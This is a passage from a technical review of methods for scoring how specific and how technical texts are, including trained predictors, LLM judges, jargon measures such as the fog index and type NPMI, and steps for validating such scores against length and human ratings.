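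Granuscore was trained on answer lists without a fixed scale, which limits how far its fine distinctions can be trusted. "England" appears as anything from the finest answer to the coarsest, depending on the question. Ellinger and colleagues did not ask people to rate the granularity of whole sentences. For longer texts, they compared sections of scientific papers, expecting introductions to be coarser than reviews of related work. Granuscore rated the introduction as coarser in 69 percent of 978 papers. They had also used these papers to choose how to average over sentences, so the figure might be somewhat lower for a new set of papers.

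### Asking an LLM to rate specificity

An LLM judge needs no labelled sentences and can apply any definition that fits in a prompt, but changing the definition effectively changes what the score measures.

D'Antonio and colleagues asked an LLM to rate a sentence's specificity as a whole number from 1 (very vague or very general) to 5 (very specific or highly concrete). Their prompt listed what counts as detail, including versions, file paths, commands, numbers and identifiable entities. It contrasted "Restart the service" with an instruction to restart nginx using a particular command on a particular machine. It also told the LLM to judge the sentence without imagining a context. *Same Text, Different Numbers* uses a prompt that counts only seven categories, such as places and percentages. The nginx instruction contains nothing from those categories, so an LLM that followed that prompt would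 give it a 0.

Other prompts combine specificity with related qualities. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses a five-point scale that covers detail, context and how easy an argument is to understand. A dense but precise argument could lose marks for being hard to read, and readers could not tell why from the score alone. *FeedEval* (2026), which evaluates feedback on student essays, bases specificity on how many of the feedback's sentences refer to the essay and how much of the essay they cover. Feedback could score well by quoting the essay often, even if it adds few details of its own.

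*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) asked an LLM to rate the specificity of comments on essays from 1 to 10, and left "specificity" undefined to avoid injecting biases. The LLM must still apply some idea of specificity, and the user has to work out afterwards which one it used.

Lugini and Litman's instructions to human annotators are a useful model because they turn the rating into a checklist. A student's contribution gets a point for each of four features: focusing on one character or scene, elaborating substantially, using vocabulary specific to the content, and giving a chain of reasons. No points means low specificity, one means medium, and two or more mean high. Two pairs of annotators reached weighted kappas of 0.71 and 0.90 with this scheme. But the vocabulary point builds some technicality into the specificity score, so anyone who wants to measure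 the two separately would need to omit it.

For answers to general questions, a prompt might say:

> Rate from 1 to 5 how much precise detail this answer gives. Count figures, dates, named people and places, stated conditions and explained causes. Count a technical term only if it narrows down what the answer claims. Ignore length, style and whether the answer is true. Give 1 to an answer like "Many factors affect whether ice floats" and 5 to an answer that explains the cause and gives a relevant figure.

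Telling a judge to ignore truth keeps the rating interpretable. If the judge lowers some scores for suspected errors but misses other errors, the result measures neither detail nor accuracy. The prompt should also specify whether the judge is given the question, because the answer "1969" is precise only to a reader who knows what it refers to.

A coarse rating scale can lower a model's score by producing ties. Ellinger and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate granularity from 1 to 4. It ordered 76.8 percent of pairs correctly across questions, seven points fewer than Granuscore, partly because it often gave both answers the same rating and the test counted ties as errors. It did better than Granuscore on a measure that leaves out ties, though Ellinger and colleagues point out that this probably removes the hardest pairs. Even so, a finer scale or a direct question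 about which answer is more specific might have closed some of the gap.

There is still little evidence that LLM ratings match human ones. D'Antonio and colleagues gave their prompt to four LLMs and compared their ratings of 80 sentences with those of three people. The rank correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the largest model had no consistent advantage. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), GPT-4o-mini came within half a point of the average human rating for 70.8 percent of comments on rock climbing. But that average is a weak standard, because it came from two annotators who rated only 24 usable samples and agreed only weakly (weighted kappa of 0.28).

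### When a word count is enough

Any of these methods should be able to beat a word count, which takes almost no computation. Word count is a strong baseline because giving more detail usually takes more words. The table shows rank correlations with human specificity ratings, all on the same test data.

| Texts | Word count | SpeciTeller | Ko and colleagues, as published | Later code, run by D'Antonio and colleagues |
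|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

SpeciTeller clearly outperforms word count only on tweets. The published version of Ko and colleagues' predictor outperforms word count on every kind of text tested, but the code that people can run does worse than word count on both kinds of review. Length is also a common baseline for the specificity of prompts, and *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) had to show that its learned measure improved on length.

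A correlation doesn't show how much a predictor adds once length is known, since the predictor may itself be correlated with length. Li and Nenkova found rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.77 between SpeciTeller's scores and length in two sets of encyclopedia articles. To account for this overlap, Ellinger and colleagues predicted human specificity ratings first from length alone and then from length and Granuscore together. They report explained deviance, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for.

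| Texts | Length alone | Length and Granuscore | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| News | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Film reviews | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Granuscore helps most with tweets, where length predicts specificity least well. The gains are modest, and for Yelp reviews few users would notice the difference. Length is a poor measure of granularity itself, however. Word count ordered only 50.5 percent of Ellinger and colleagues' answer pairs correctly, which is about chance.

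A trained predictor is most likely to be worth using when the texts have similar lengths, as when a program chooses among several one-paragraph answers to the same question, because a word count can hardly separate them. A predictor also makes sense when the texts resemble its training data, when writers or models have a reason to pad their answers, or when some of the texts have been simplified. In Li and Nenkova's comparison of Wikipedia with its simplified version, the simpler text had a lower SpeciTeller score in 71 percent of the pairs that differed but was shorter in only 55 percent.

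The work needed to use these methods varies widely. Granuscore comes as an installable package, while SpeciTeller needs Python 2.7, which is long outdated. Ko and colleagues' method must be retrained for each kind of text, for which they used between 12,000 and 95,000 unlabelled examples. An LLM judge needs a separate call for every text, and changing the model or the prompt can change the scores. For a rough ranking of texts that differ greatly in length, all of these methods are hard to justify over counting words.

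## Measuring how technical a text is

Length predicts specificity ratings well but technicality poorly, because a long text can consist of everyday words. Technicality scores instead count particular kinds of words, and differ mainly in which kinds they count.

The most direct approach uses a list of specialist terms:

$$\text{list share} = \frac{\text{words on the list}}{\text{all words}}.$$

The technical and correct answer about ice has 15 words, not counting the number and its unit. A hypothetical list of physics and chemistry terms might include six of them ("hydrogen", "bonds", "molecules", "hexagonal", "lattice" and "density"), so 40 percent of the words would count as technical.

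Counting long words avoids the need for a list. The Gunning fog index, a readability formula from the 1950s, combines long words with sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \times \frac{\text{words of three or more syllables}}{\text{words}}\right).$$

Four of the 15 words (26.7%) in the same answer have at least three syllables, so its fog index is 0.4 × (15 + 26.7), or 16.7. The table gives both measures for all four answers about ice, after adding the other answers' physics and chemistry terms to the list.

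| Answer | Words | On the specialist list | Three or more syllables | Fog index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 18 | 0% | 0% | 7.2 |
| Technical and correct | 15 | 40% | 27% | 16.7 |
| Technical and wrong | 16 | 38% | 13% | 11.4 |
| Vague and full of jargon | 15 | 33% | 40% | 22.0 |

The vague answer has the highest fog index although it explains nothing. The wrong answer has a lower fog index than the correct one, but only because "cubic" and "surface tension" have shorter words than "hexagonal" and "density". General words such as "behaviour" and "implications" raise the fog index, while short technical terms such as "lattice" and "phase" do not.

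### Separating field terms from elaborate vocabulary

Some long words are terms that the subject requires, and others are general words that a writer could easily replace with shorter ones. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, measures them separately in 32,638 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. The method finds every word of three or more syllables and looks it up in a lexicon of the field's terms:

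$$\text{domain jargon} = \frac{\text{syllables in long words on the lexicon}}{\text{all words}},$$

$$\text{non-domain lexical complexity} = \frac{\text{syllables in long words not on the lexicon}}{\text{all words}}.$$

Suppose we score the vague answer about ice using the invented list as the lexicon. "Thermodynamic", "intermolecular", "aqueous" and "buoyancy" have 17 syllables in total, so domain jargon is 17/15, or 1.13. "Behaviour" and "implications" have seven, so non-domain complexity is 7/15, or 0.47. The technical and correct answer scores 0.87 for domain jargon and 0 for non-domain complexity, because all its long words are domain terms.

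Zheng introduced this split after having to withdraw earlier findings. Word lists meant to catch complex or hyped-up prose had mostly matched ordinary machine-learning vocabulary, so they measured a paper's topic instead of its style. A paper on reinforcement learning has to use the long word "reinforcement" even if it is plainly written, while a paper on graphs can use the short word "graph". If reviewers favoured reinforcement learning that year, a score without the split would make them appear to favour long words.

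The two measures can also change at different rates. Between 2018 and 2025, average non-domain complexity in the abstracts rose by about a third, while domain jargon rose by 8 percent. A combined score would have risen by 18 percent, without showing that nearly three quarters of the increase came from general vocabulary.

One of the seven findings Zheng withdrew relied on a search for numerals that was meant to find results but matched model names. Zheng now requires anyone using a word list or search pattern to print its 20 most frequent matches in context before interpreting the score. This check takes a few minutes and would expose most lists that accidentally measure topic.

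Zheng counted syllables with a pronouncing dictionary because programs that use hyphenation rules systematically undercount them. Scores from the two methods are not comparable. With either method, the split still leaves short field terms such as "loss" and "prior" out of domain jargon.

### A general-purpose jargon detector

A specialist list covers only one field. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, present a tool for any field, the De-Jargonizer, which treats words as jargon if they are rare in the news. They counted the words in about 250,000 BBC articles from 2012 to 2015, more than 90 million words in total. A word that occurs more than 1,000 times is common, one that occurs between 50 and 1,000 times is mid-frequency, and anything rarer is jargon. The score starts at 100 and falls as the text gets harder:

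$$\text{score} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\%\text{ mid-frequency words}) - (\%\text{ jargon}).$$

In one example, a biology abstract has 16 percent mid-frequency words and 27 percent jargon, so its score is 100 − 8 − 27 = 65. The lay summary of the same paper has 20 percent mid-frequency words and 8 percent jargon, so its score is 100 − 10 − 8 = 82.

To test the tool, Rakedzon and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals. Jargon averaged 10 percent of words in abstracts and 8 percent in lay summaries in *PLOS Computational Biology*, and 17 and 12 percent in *PLOS Genetics*. Abstracts had more jargon on average, as expected, but the standard deviations were 4 to 6 percentage points, so the tool will often rank one paper's abstract as plainer than another's lay summary. Even the lay summaries had far more jargon than the 2 percent that earlier research on reading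 suggests as a limit for accurate comprehension.

News frequency works well for technical words that have become familiar. The De-Jargonizer classes "Alzheimer's" as common, while an older set of word lists had no entry for it. But the tool counts each form of a word separately, so it marks "functionally" as jargon. It also can't detect when a familiar word has a technical meaning. In one text it marked "fatigue" as mid-frequency, although the writer meant the weakening of a material under repeated stress.

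### Type NPMI

Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, learn each field's vocabulary from the field's own texts. They use type NPMI (normalized pointwise mutual information for word types), which compares how often a word $t$ occurs in a field $f$ with how often it occurs overall:

$$\text{NPMI}_f(t) = \frac{\log\big(P(t \mid f)/P(t)\big)}{-\log P(t, f)}.$$

Here $P(t \mid f)$ is the word's share of all words in the field, and $P(t)$ is its share of all words in the collection. $P(t, f)$ is the probability that a word drawn at random from the collection is $t$ and comes from the field. The score is 0 if the word is as common in the field as overall, and positive if it is more common in the field.

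Suppose a collection has a million words, of which 100,000 come from chemistry papers. The counts are invented.

| Word | Count in chemistry | Count overall | Type NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| lattice | 80 | 100 | 0.22 |
| water | 300 | 800 | 0.16 |
| significant | 60 | 400 | 0.04 |
| the | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

"Lattice" makes up 0.0008 of the chemistry words and 0.0001 of all words, a ratio of 8. Its joint probability with chemistry is 0.00008. With natural logarithms, the score is 2.08/9.43, or 0.22.

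Lucy and colleagues score only words that occur at least 20 times in a field and count a word as discipline-specific if its score is above 0.1. A text's technicality is the share of its words that pass this cut-off. "Water" would pass in the invented example, although every reader knows it, because type NPMI measures how typical a word is of a field, not how hard it is to understand.

The real data were 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields, plus Wikipedia text to represent more general writing. "Treebank" in natural language processing and "antidumping" in international trade both scored 0.40. Even the most typical words score far below 1, because a word could reach 1 only if the field's texts contained no other word. A cut-off of 0.1 is therefore stricter than it looks, and the main comparisons gave similar results at 0.2.

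Lucy and colleagues also scored each meaning of a word separately, because familiar words can have technical meanings. A language model suggests substitutes for each occurrence of a word, and an algorithm groups the occurrences by which substitutes tend to appear together. They then apply the same formula to each group. In pure mathematics, the score of "power" rises from -0.02 for the word as a whole to 0.19 for its mathematical sense. This would help with words like "fatigue", but the most demanding step took about 90 hours of computation on graphics processors. Both versions score single words, so they handle phrases such as "surface tension" only indirectly.

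### Code-like tokens

Writing about software is often technical because it contains commands, file names and settings, which ordinary word lists miss. A simple score is the share of code-like tokens, where a token is any string of characters between spaces:

$$\text{code share} = \frac{\text{code-like tokens}}{\text{all tokens}}.$$

The user has to decide what counts as code-like. One possible rule includes anything formatted as code and anything that mixes letters with digits, slashes or underscores. The instruction "Run `systemctl restart nginx` on web-01 after editing /etc/nginx/nginx.conf" has nine tokens. Five of them count under this rule (the three in the command, the machine name and the file path), so the code share is 56 percent. If someone copies the sentence into a plain text file, the command loses its formatting and the share drops to 22 percent.

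How the text is prepared can change the score just as much. D'Antonio and colleagues deleted code blocks from software documentation before scoring its specificity but kept code within sentences. For a stricter comparison, they also dropped strings that were mostly commands or paths and strings in which fewer than 60 percent of the characters were letters. The 60 percent rule catches only extreme cases, since 88 percent of the characters in the nginx instruction are letters.

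A high code share may also reflect step-by-step guidance rather than technicality. *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (2026), which tracks changes in operating instructions for engineers, counts code blocks and list items as signs of such guidance. A beginner's tutorial could easily have a higher code share than an expert's discussion of the same software.

### Asking an LLM whether a term is jargon

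An LLM can take context into account, so in principle it could distinguish fatigue in a person from fatigue in a metal. Evaluators usually give the LLM a term and the surrounding passage and ask it to answer yes or no to whether the term is technical. The text's score is the share of terms for which the LLM answers yes.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models identify jargon in notes from medical records. They asked the models whether each term was "specialized terminology a layperson would not understand". Half of the 2,990 test terms were jargon, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, was right 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for a version with extra training on medical text. Rewording the prompt changed the general-purpose model's accuracy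 by less than two percentage points.

Where the two models disagreed, nearly all of the medical model's errors were ordinary words that it labeled as jargon, such as "elevated" and "vaccination", while nearly all of the general model's errors were jargon that it missed, such as "dressings" for wound coverings. The general model chose the right definition of a term from five options 76.1 percent of the time, but it was much worse at judging what a layperson would know.

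The labels may account for some of the errors. Experts had marked all the test terms as hard for someone with a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then moved a term to the non-jargon group if a program found its medical definition similar enough to a non-medical one in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Some terms counted as wrongly labeled jargon may therefore be difficult for patients.

In a second test, on abstracts from materials science, the general model reached 73.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how technical each word outside the field's terminology sounded on a five-level scale, and Keng and Sun drew the non-jargon words evenly from the top three levels. Only the top level contained look-alikes, which are technical terms from other fields, such as "eigenvector" and "stochastic". The other two held easier words such as "temperature" and "configuration". A model could therefore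 do quite well while mistaking many look-alikes for jargon. The prompt adds to the difficulty by defining materials science jargon as terminology that outsiders would not understand. Outsiders would not understand "eigenvector" either, although it is not a materials science term.

These results come from two models with eight billion parameters each, and the much larger models of late 2026 may do better. But even moderate error rates distort a score, because most words in ordinary text are not jargon. Suppose an answer has 100 terms, ten of them jargon, and the LLM correctly flags seven of the ten but also flags a fifth of the other 90. The measured share of jargon is then 25 percent instead of 10, and 18 of the 25 flagged terms are ordinary words.

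Another option is to give a whole text a single label. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to label 369,837 questions for features such as "domain specificity" and measured how often GPT-4o gave false answers to paraphrases of them. Domain specificity had almost no association with the risk of a false answer after adjusting for other features of the question (coefficient 0.003, p = 0.69). Questions that lacked specificity had more than twice the odds of being in a higher risk category. However, the labels describe the questions, so the result does not show whether technical answers are more or less reliable. Errors in a yes-or-no label would also tend to hide a real association.

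### Technicality and expert preference

Technicality could still serve as a proxy for quality if experts preferred more technical texts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports the widest test of this so far, using real decisions instead of asking raters to compare texts. For nineteen tasks, it computed type NPMI and scored each text by the share of its words above the same cut-off of 0.1.

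| How people chose | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Votes, follows or citations by a community | Upvotes for short stories and for jokes; followers of web novels; votes on programming answers and on mathematics answers; citations of research papers |
| A decision to accept or reject | Acceptance of ICLR papers; merging of proposed code changes; programming and mathematics answers accepted by the asker; comments on proposed rules that a US agency answered; press releases that news outlets picked up |
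| Selection of the best from a pool | Papers chosen for a spotlight or talk; winners of two humour contests; programming and mathematics answers that won a bounty; comments that led an agency to change a rule; model solutions to competition mathematics problems |

The jargon share predicted none of these labels. Its AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.56. An AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen preferred text has a higher jargon share than a randomly chosen text that people passed over, so 0.56 is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The largest departure from chance was towards plainer texts, since an AUC of 0.40 means that the preferred text would have the lower jargon share in about 60 percent of comparisons.

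This is good evidence against a general rule that people prefer technical texts, but weaker evidence about what experts prefer. Specialists made only some of the decisions, such as when reviewers accepted papers or maintainers merged code. Anonymous readers voted on the jokes and stories, and the people who accepted answers on help sites had asked the questions because they didn't know the answers.

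The score was also an imperfect measure of technicality. It classed 36 percent of the words in the humour tasks as jargon, with "contest", "prompt" and "hashtag" among the most typical. The top words in mathematics included the typesetting commands "frac" and "sqrt", and those in fiction included "sighed" and "nodded". In addition, AUC detects only a steady trend, so a preference for a moderate amount of jargon could leave it near 0.5.

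Citations are another sign of what specialists value, but their relationship to technical language varies by field. Lucy and colleagues found that abstracts with a larger share of discipline-specific words received more citations in mathematics and sociology but fewer in chemistry and computer science, after accounting for factors such as length and number of authors. In all 19 fields they examined, abstracts with a larger share of these words were cited by a less diverse set of subfields. Preferences can also change over time. Zheng found that ICLR reviewers had slightly preferred papers with more domain jargon, but that this preference had disappeared by 2023–2025. A technicality score therefore needs to be checked in each field before it is used as a sign of quality.

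### Whose jargon, for which reader, and counted how

The first choice is which field's vocabulary to count. An answer about ice could be full of economics terms and still score highly on a general detector. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) therefore distinguishes jargon density (how much jargon a text has) from appropriateness (whether the jargon suits the field). A general detector such as the De-Jargonizer measures density. Type NPMI comes closer to measuring appropriateness if the user scores the text against the field of the question.

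The intended reader matters as much as the field. The De-Jargonizer assumes someone who reads the news, and the experts who labelled the medical notes imagined a reader with a seventh-grade education. Specialists also differ in which terms they know. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) trained a separate model for each reader to predict which terms that person would know. Its data, according to *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025), consist of about 11,000 labels from 11 computer science researchers, who marked terms from 100 abstracts as familiar or unfamiliar.

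Few users can collect that many labels, but describing the reader in the prompt is easy. *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of two readers, including what they regularly read and wrote about, the university classes they had taken and how they rated their own expertise, and asked it to pick out the terms each reader would find difficult. If a score is meant for the general public, the prompt should say so, because the word "jargon" alone doesn't specify who the reader is.

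The last choice is whether to count jargon per word or per text. Three unfamiliar terms in a 15-word answer make up 20 percent of its words, while 30 in a 300-word answer make up only 10 percent, yet the second answer gives the reader ten times as many terms to look up. The share is useful for comparing style across texts of different lengths, but the number of different terms better reflects the effort of reading a text. Counting each term once also keeps a text from looking more technical because it repeats a term it has already explained. A third option, from Lucy and colleagues, is to record the highest NPMI among the first few words, then among the first few dozen, and so on. This shows how soon a reader meets specialist language, which may matter more than the average if people stop reading at the first term they don't know.

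## Validating a score on your own texts

A score that tracks readers' ratings of tweets may measure something else on software manuals or medical answers, so each new collection of texts needs its own check. D'Antonio and colleagues thoroughly checked a score on technical documentation, and others can follow their steps. Comparing predictors, controlling for length and inspecting cues require only the texts and a computer. Controlled edits require some rewriting by hand, and the last two steps, collecting human ratings and testing the decision itself, require people.

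D'Antonio and colleagues compared Wikipedia, their sample of general prose, with the documentation of GitHub (a site for hosting code), Ansible (a tool for automating servers) and the programming language Python. They scored every sentence with SpeciTeller, which was trained on news, and with the later public code of Ko and colleagues' predictor, which adapts to each collection. They added Granuscore, which measures granularity, for comparison. The 1.3 million sentences were unlabelled, so the large comparisons show how the scores behave but not which predictor is more accurate.

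### Step 1: Compare predictors on the same sentences

Two predictors that both measure specificity should put the same sentences in roughly the same order.

| | Wikipedia | GitHub | Ansible | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 900,406 | 170,798 | 44,452 | 179,549 |
| Average sentence length | 22.0 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| SpeciTeller, average score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Ko and colleagues' later code, average score | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
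| Rank correlation between the two | 0.510 | 0.070 | -0.066 | 0.443 |

The two predictors' sentence rankings correlated moderately on Wikipedia and Python, but almost not at all on GitHub and Ansible. SpeciTeller's average score was far higher for Wikipedia than for any of the technical documentation, while the other predictor's averages were higher for GitHub and Ansible than for Wikipedia. The averages are weaker evidence because the later code pulls scores towards a common mean, but that pull alone can't explain the low correlations, which depend only on the order of sentences within a collection.

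Granuscore gave yet another order, with Wikipedia the most fine-grained and GitHub the coarsest. But it measures a different property, so its order can't show which predictor is right.

If a predictor's training involves chance, it also helps to train it more than once. Users can't control all of the randomness in Ko and colleagues' code, so D'Antonio and colleagues trained it three times on each collection. For the Python documentation, the average scores were 0.42, 0.07 and 0.36, so a single training run could have led to very different conclusions about how specific that documentation is.

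Leftover formatting could also have caused the differences, so D'Antonio and colleagues repeated the comparison with their stricter filter for code and formatting. SpeciTeller's gap between Wikipedia and each technical collection grew, so formatting had not created the gaps. But the filter kept only 36 percent of the Wikipedia sentences and 71 percent of the Python ones, and it reversed the order of GitHub and Ansible. Because a strict filter changes which texts are studied, it is best to report results with and without it.

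### Step 2: Control for length

Wikipedia's sentences are nearly twice as long as those in the Ansible and Python documentation, and longer sentences tend to get higher specificity scores. Length standardization estimates what the averages would be if every collection had the same mix of sentence lengths. For each collection $c$, it takes the average score $\bar{s}_{c,\ell}$ of the sentences of length $\ell$ and combines these averages with shared weights:

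$$\bar{s}_c^{\,*} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, \bar{s}_{c,\ell}.$$

The weight $w_\ell$ is the share of sentences with length $\ell$, averaged over all the collections.

Suppose an encyclopedia has 20 percent short sentences, with an average score of 0.4, and 80 percent long ones, with an average of 0.8. A manual has 80 percent short sentences, averaging 0.3, and 20 percent long ones, averaging 0.6. The overall averages are 0.72 and 0.36, a gap of 0.36. If each text had half short and half long sentences, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.45, and the gap would shrink to 0.15, or 42 percent of its original size.

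D'Antonio and colleagues used only sentence lengths for which every collection had at least 100 sentences from at least 20 documents. Without such a rule, a few odd sentences could receive a large weight. The table gives the gap in SpeciTeller scores between Wikipedia and each technical collection.

| Sentences | Collection | Raw gap | Standardized gap | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | GitHub | 0.257 | 0.243 | 94.5% |
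| All | Ansible | 0.328 | 0.271 | 82.6% |
| All | Python | 0.461 | 0.329 | 71.3% |
| Filtered | GitHub | 0.425 | 0.304 | 71.6% |
| Filtered | Ansible | 0.376 | 0.258 | 68.5% |
| Filtered | Python | 0.481 | 0.236 | 49.1% |

Length therefore accounts for between a twentieth and about half of each gap. The remainder could come from real differences in detail or from errors in how SpeciTeller scores technical prose, and standardization doesn't separate the two. The standardized gap is also an average across lengths, and the size of the gap varies with length. At the five lengths D'Antonio and colleagues examined, the GitHub gap ranged from 0.067 to 0.353.

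Standardization didn't reconcile the predictors either. With the later code of Ko and colleagues, GitHub's lead over Wikipedia grew from 0.05 to 0.09.

Other metrics depend on length much more heavily. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) found that several measures lost most of their power to distinguish the output of different language models once it controlled for length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that learned measures of translation quality had a weaker length bias when they were given a reference translation, plausibly because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Specificity scores are normally computed without a reference text.

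### Step 3: Inspect the cues

The next step is to correlate the score with simple text properties that a program can compute. D'Antonio and colleagues used sentence length, the share of technical or code-like tokens, and mean TF-IDF, a rarity measure from search engines. The table shows how SpeciTeller's scores correlated with each.

| Cue | Wikipedia | GitHub | Ansible | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
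| Sentence length | 0.754 | 0.417 | 0.312 | 0.242 |
| Mean TF-IDF | -0.729 | -0.387 | -0.229 | -0.167 |
| Share of code-like tokens | 0.359 | 0.424 | 0.374 | 0.334 |

People use both SpeciTeller and mean TF-IDF to measure specificity, yet on Wikipedia they ranked sentences in largely opposite orders. D'Antonio and colleagues explain this only in part, noting that rare words may be a sign of detail but that rarity alone is not specificity. They also warn that these correlations show which cues accompany a score but not why the model gave it.

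The arithmetic of TF-IDF probably explains much of the rest. Many programs multiply a word's IDF by its share of the words in the text, or rescale the weights in a similar way. If a sentence has $n$ different words and each occurs once, every word's share is $1/n$, so

$$\text{mean TF-IDF} = \frac{\text{mean IDF}}{n}.$$

If TF-IDF is divided by sentence length, a five-word sentence with a mean IDF of 4 scores 0.8, and a 25-word sentence with equally rare words scores 0.16. SpeciTeller's scores rise with length, so the two measures move in opposite directions as sentences get longer, even when the words are equally rare. The correlation of -0.682 on Wikipedia between SpeciTeller's scores and the highest TF-IDF in each sentence fits this explanation. Without the division, the highest TF-IDF would tend to rise with length. Anyone who uses TF-IDF as a specificity score should therefore check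 how the program scales it.

The same score can also reflect different features of the text in different collections. On Wikipedia, a high SpeciTeller score mostly goes with a long sentence. On GitHub, code-like tokens predict the score as well as length does, and on Python they predict it better. A cut-off such as "reject anything below 0.5" chosen for one collection would therefore not carry over to another.

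Learned measures of overall quality can also depend on such cues. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found evidence that scores for summaries and chatbot replies may rely on length, word overlap and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model). They reduced the resulting errors by designing a score to avoid these features.

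### Step 4: Make controlled edits

Changing a sentence in a known direction and measuring the change in score gives a result that is easier to interpret than a correlation across different sentences, which vary in many ways at once. D'Antonio and colleagues rewrote 60 sentences from the GitHub and Ansible documentation to add detail, remove detail, or paraphrase while keeping the level of detail the same. They counted a paraphrase as successful if SpeciTeller's score changed by no more than 0.05.

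| Collection | Edit | Number | Mean change | Median change | As intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Add detail | 10 | 0.124 | 0.036 | 100% |
| GitHub | Remove detail | 10 | -0.180 | -0.162 | 100% |
| GitHub | Paraphrase | 10 | -0.001 | -0.003 | 80% |
| Ansible | Add detail | 8 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 75% |
| Ansible | Remove detail | 12 | -0.161 | -0.023 | 92% |
| Ansible | Paraphrase | 10 | -0.103 | -0.005 | 80% |

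The directions of the changes are encouraging, but many of the changes are tiny. In both collections, the median change from adding detail is smaller than 0.05, the limit within which a paraphrase counts as unchanged. Some paraphrases also moved the score a lot. Eight of the ten Ansible paraphrases stayed within 0.05, but the mean change was -0.103, so at least one of the other two must have lowered the score by more than 0.3.

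It helps to read the sentences as well as the averages, because a single flawed edit can account for most of an increase. One of the eight Ansible additions put "such as such as 02d 23h 58m 59s" after "An example to show a host uptime in days/hours/minutes/seconds", and the score rose from 0.277 to 0.595. Some increase is reasonable because the edit adds a concrete example, but it also repeats "such as" by mistake and gives the time in an odd format. This edit accounts for about three quarters of the total increase across the eight additions, and the other seven raised the score by only about 0.016 on average.

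Adding detail to a text also makes it longer, so a rise in the score may partly reflect the extra words. A useful control is to add equally long filler, such as "as is often the case in situations of this kind", to each original. If the filler raises the score as much as real detail does, the score is mostly measuring length.

Scores from language models also need a check for noise. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, studied models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Adding a space changed the models' scores about half as much as rewriting a paragraph did. At reduced numerical precision, rounding error accounted for most of the score changes, so they repeated the scoring at full precision. A score change after an edit means little unless it is clearly larger than the changes caused by a stray space or by rounding.

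### Step 5: Compare with human ratings

D'Antonio and colleagues compared LLM judges with people on 80 sentences, half from the GitHub documentation and half from the Ansible documentation. The three human raters had no special expertise and agreed only weakly, with pairwise weighted kappas of about 0.20 to 0.30 on Ansible and 0.07 to 0.49 on GitHub. The table shows the LLM judges' results separately for GitHub and Ansible and adds the other scores. Each figure is a rank correlation with the three raters' pooled ratings.

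| Score | Ansible | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciTeller | 0.480 | 0.715 |
| Ko and colleagues' later code, three runs | 0.48 to 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Granuscore, with its sign reversed | 0.612 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.481 | 0.673 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 0.594 |

With so few sentences, most of the differences are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for SpeciTeller on Ansible runs from 0.126 to 0.723, which covers every other score in that column. The results also depend heavily on who did the rating. On GitHub, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings correlated at 0.787 with one person's and at 0.028 with another's. D'Antonio and colleagues also drew the sentences from the extremes and the middle of SpeciTeller's range, which probably makes SpeciTeller's correlations higher than they would be on random sentences.

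A correlation can also hide problems at the top of the scale. The fifth of the Ansible sentences with the highest SpeciTeller scores had an average score of almost exactly 1, but people rated them less specific than the next two fifths. Someone who wanted the most specific sentences would do worse by taking the highest-scoring fifth than by taking the next two.

Better instructions may produce more consistent ratings. In *Improving the Annotation of Sentence Specificity*, Li, O'Daniel and colleagues asked three people to judge how much more information a reader would need to understand who or what a news sentence is about and what happened. The ratings of 543 sentences had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency among raters) of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for random ratings with the same overall distribution. Computing the chance level is therefore better than assuming it is zero. When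 the researchers averaged the ratings over whole articles, the correlation between each pair of raters rose to 0.98, so people who disagree about single sentences may still agree about documents.

Crowd workers can reach similar consistency. Ko and colleagues started with nine workers per sentence, excluded those who agreed too little with the others, and kept sentences with at least five remaining ratings. The remaining ratings had alphas of 0.68 to 0.70, though excluding workers who disagree makes agreement look higher than it would be in a new group.

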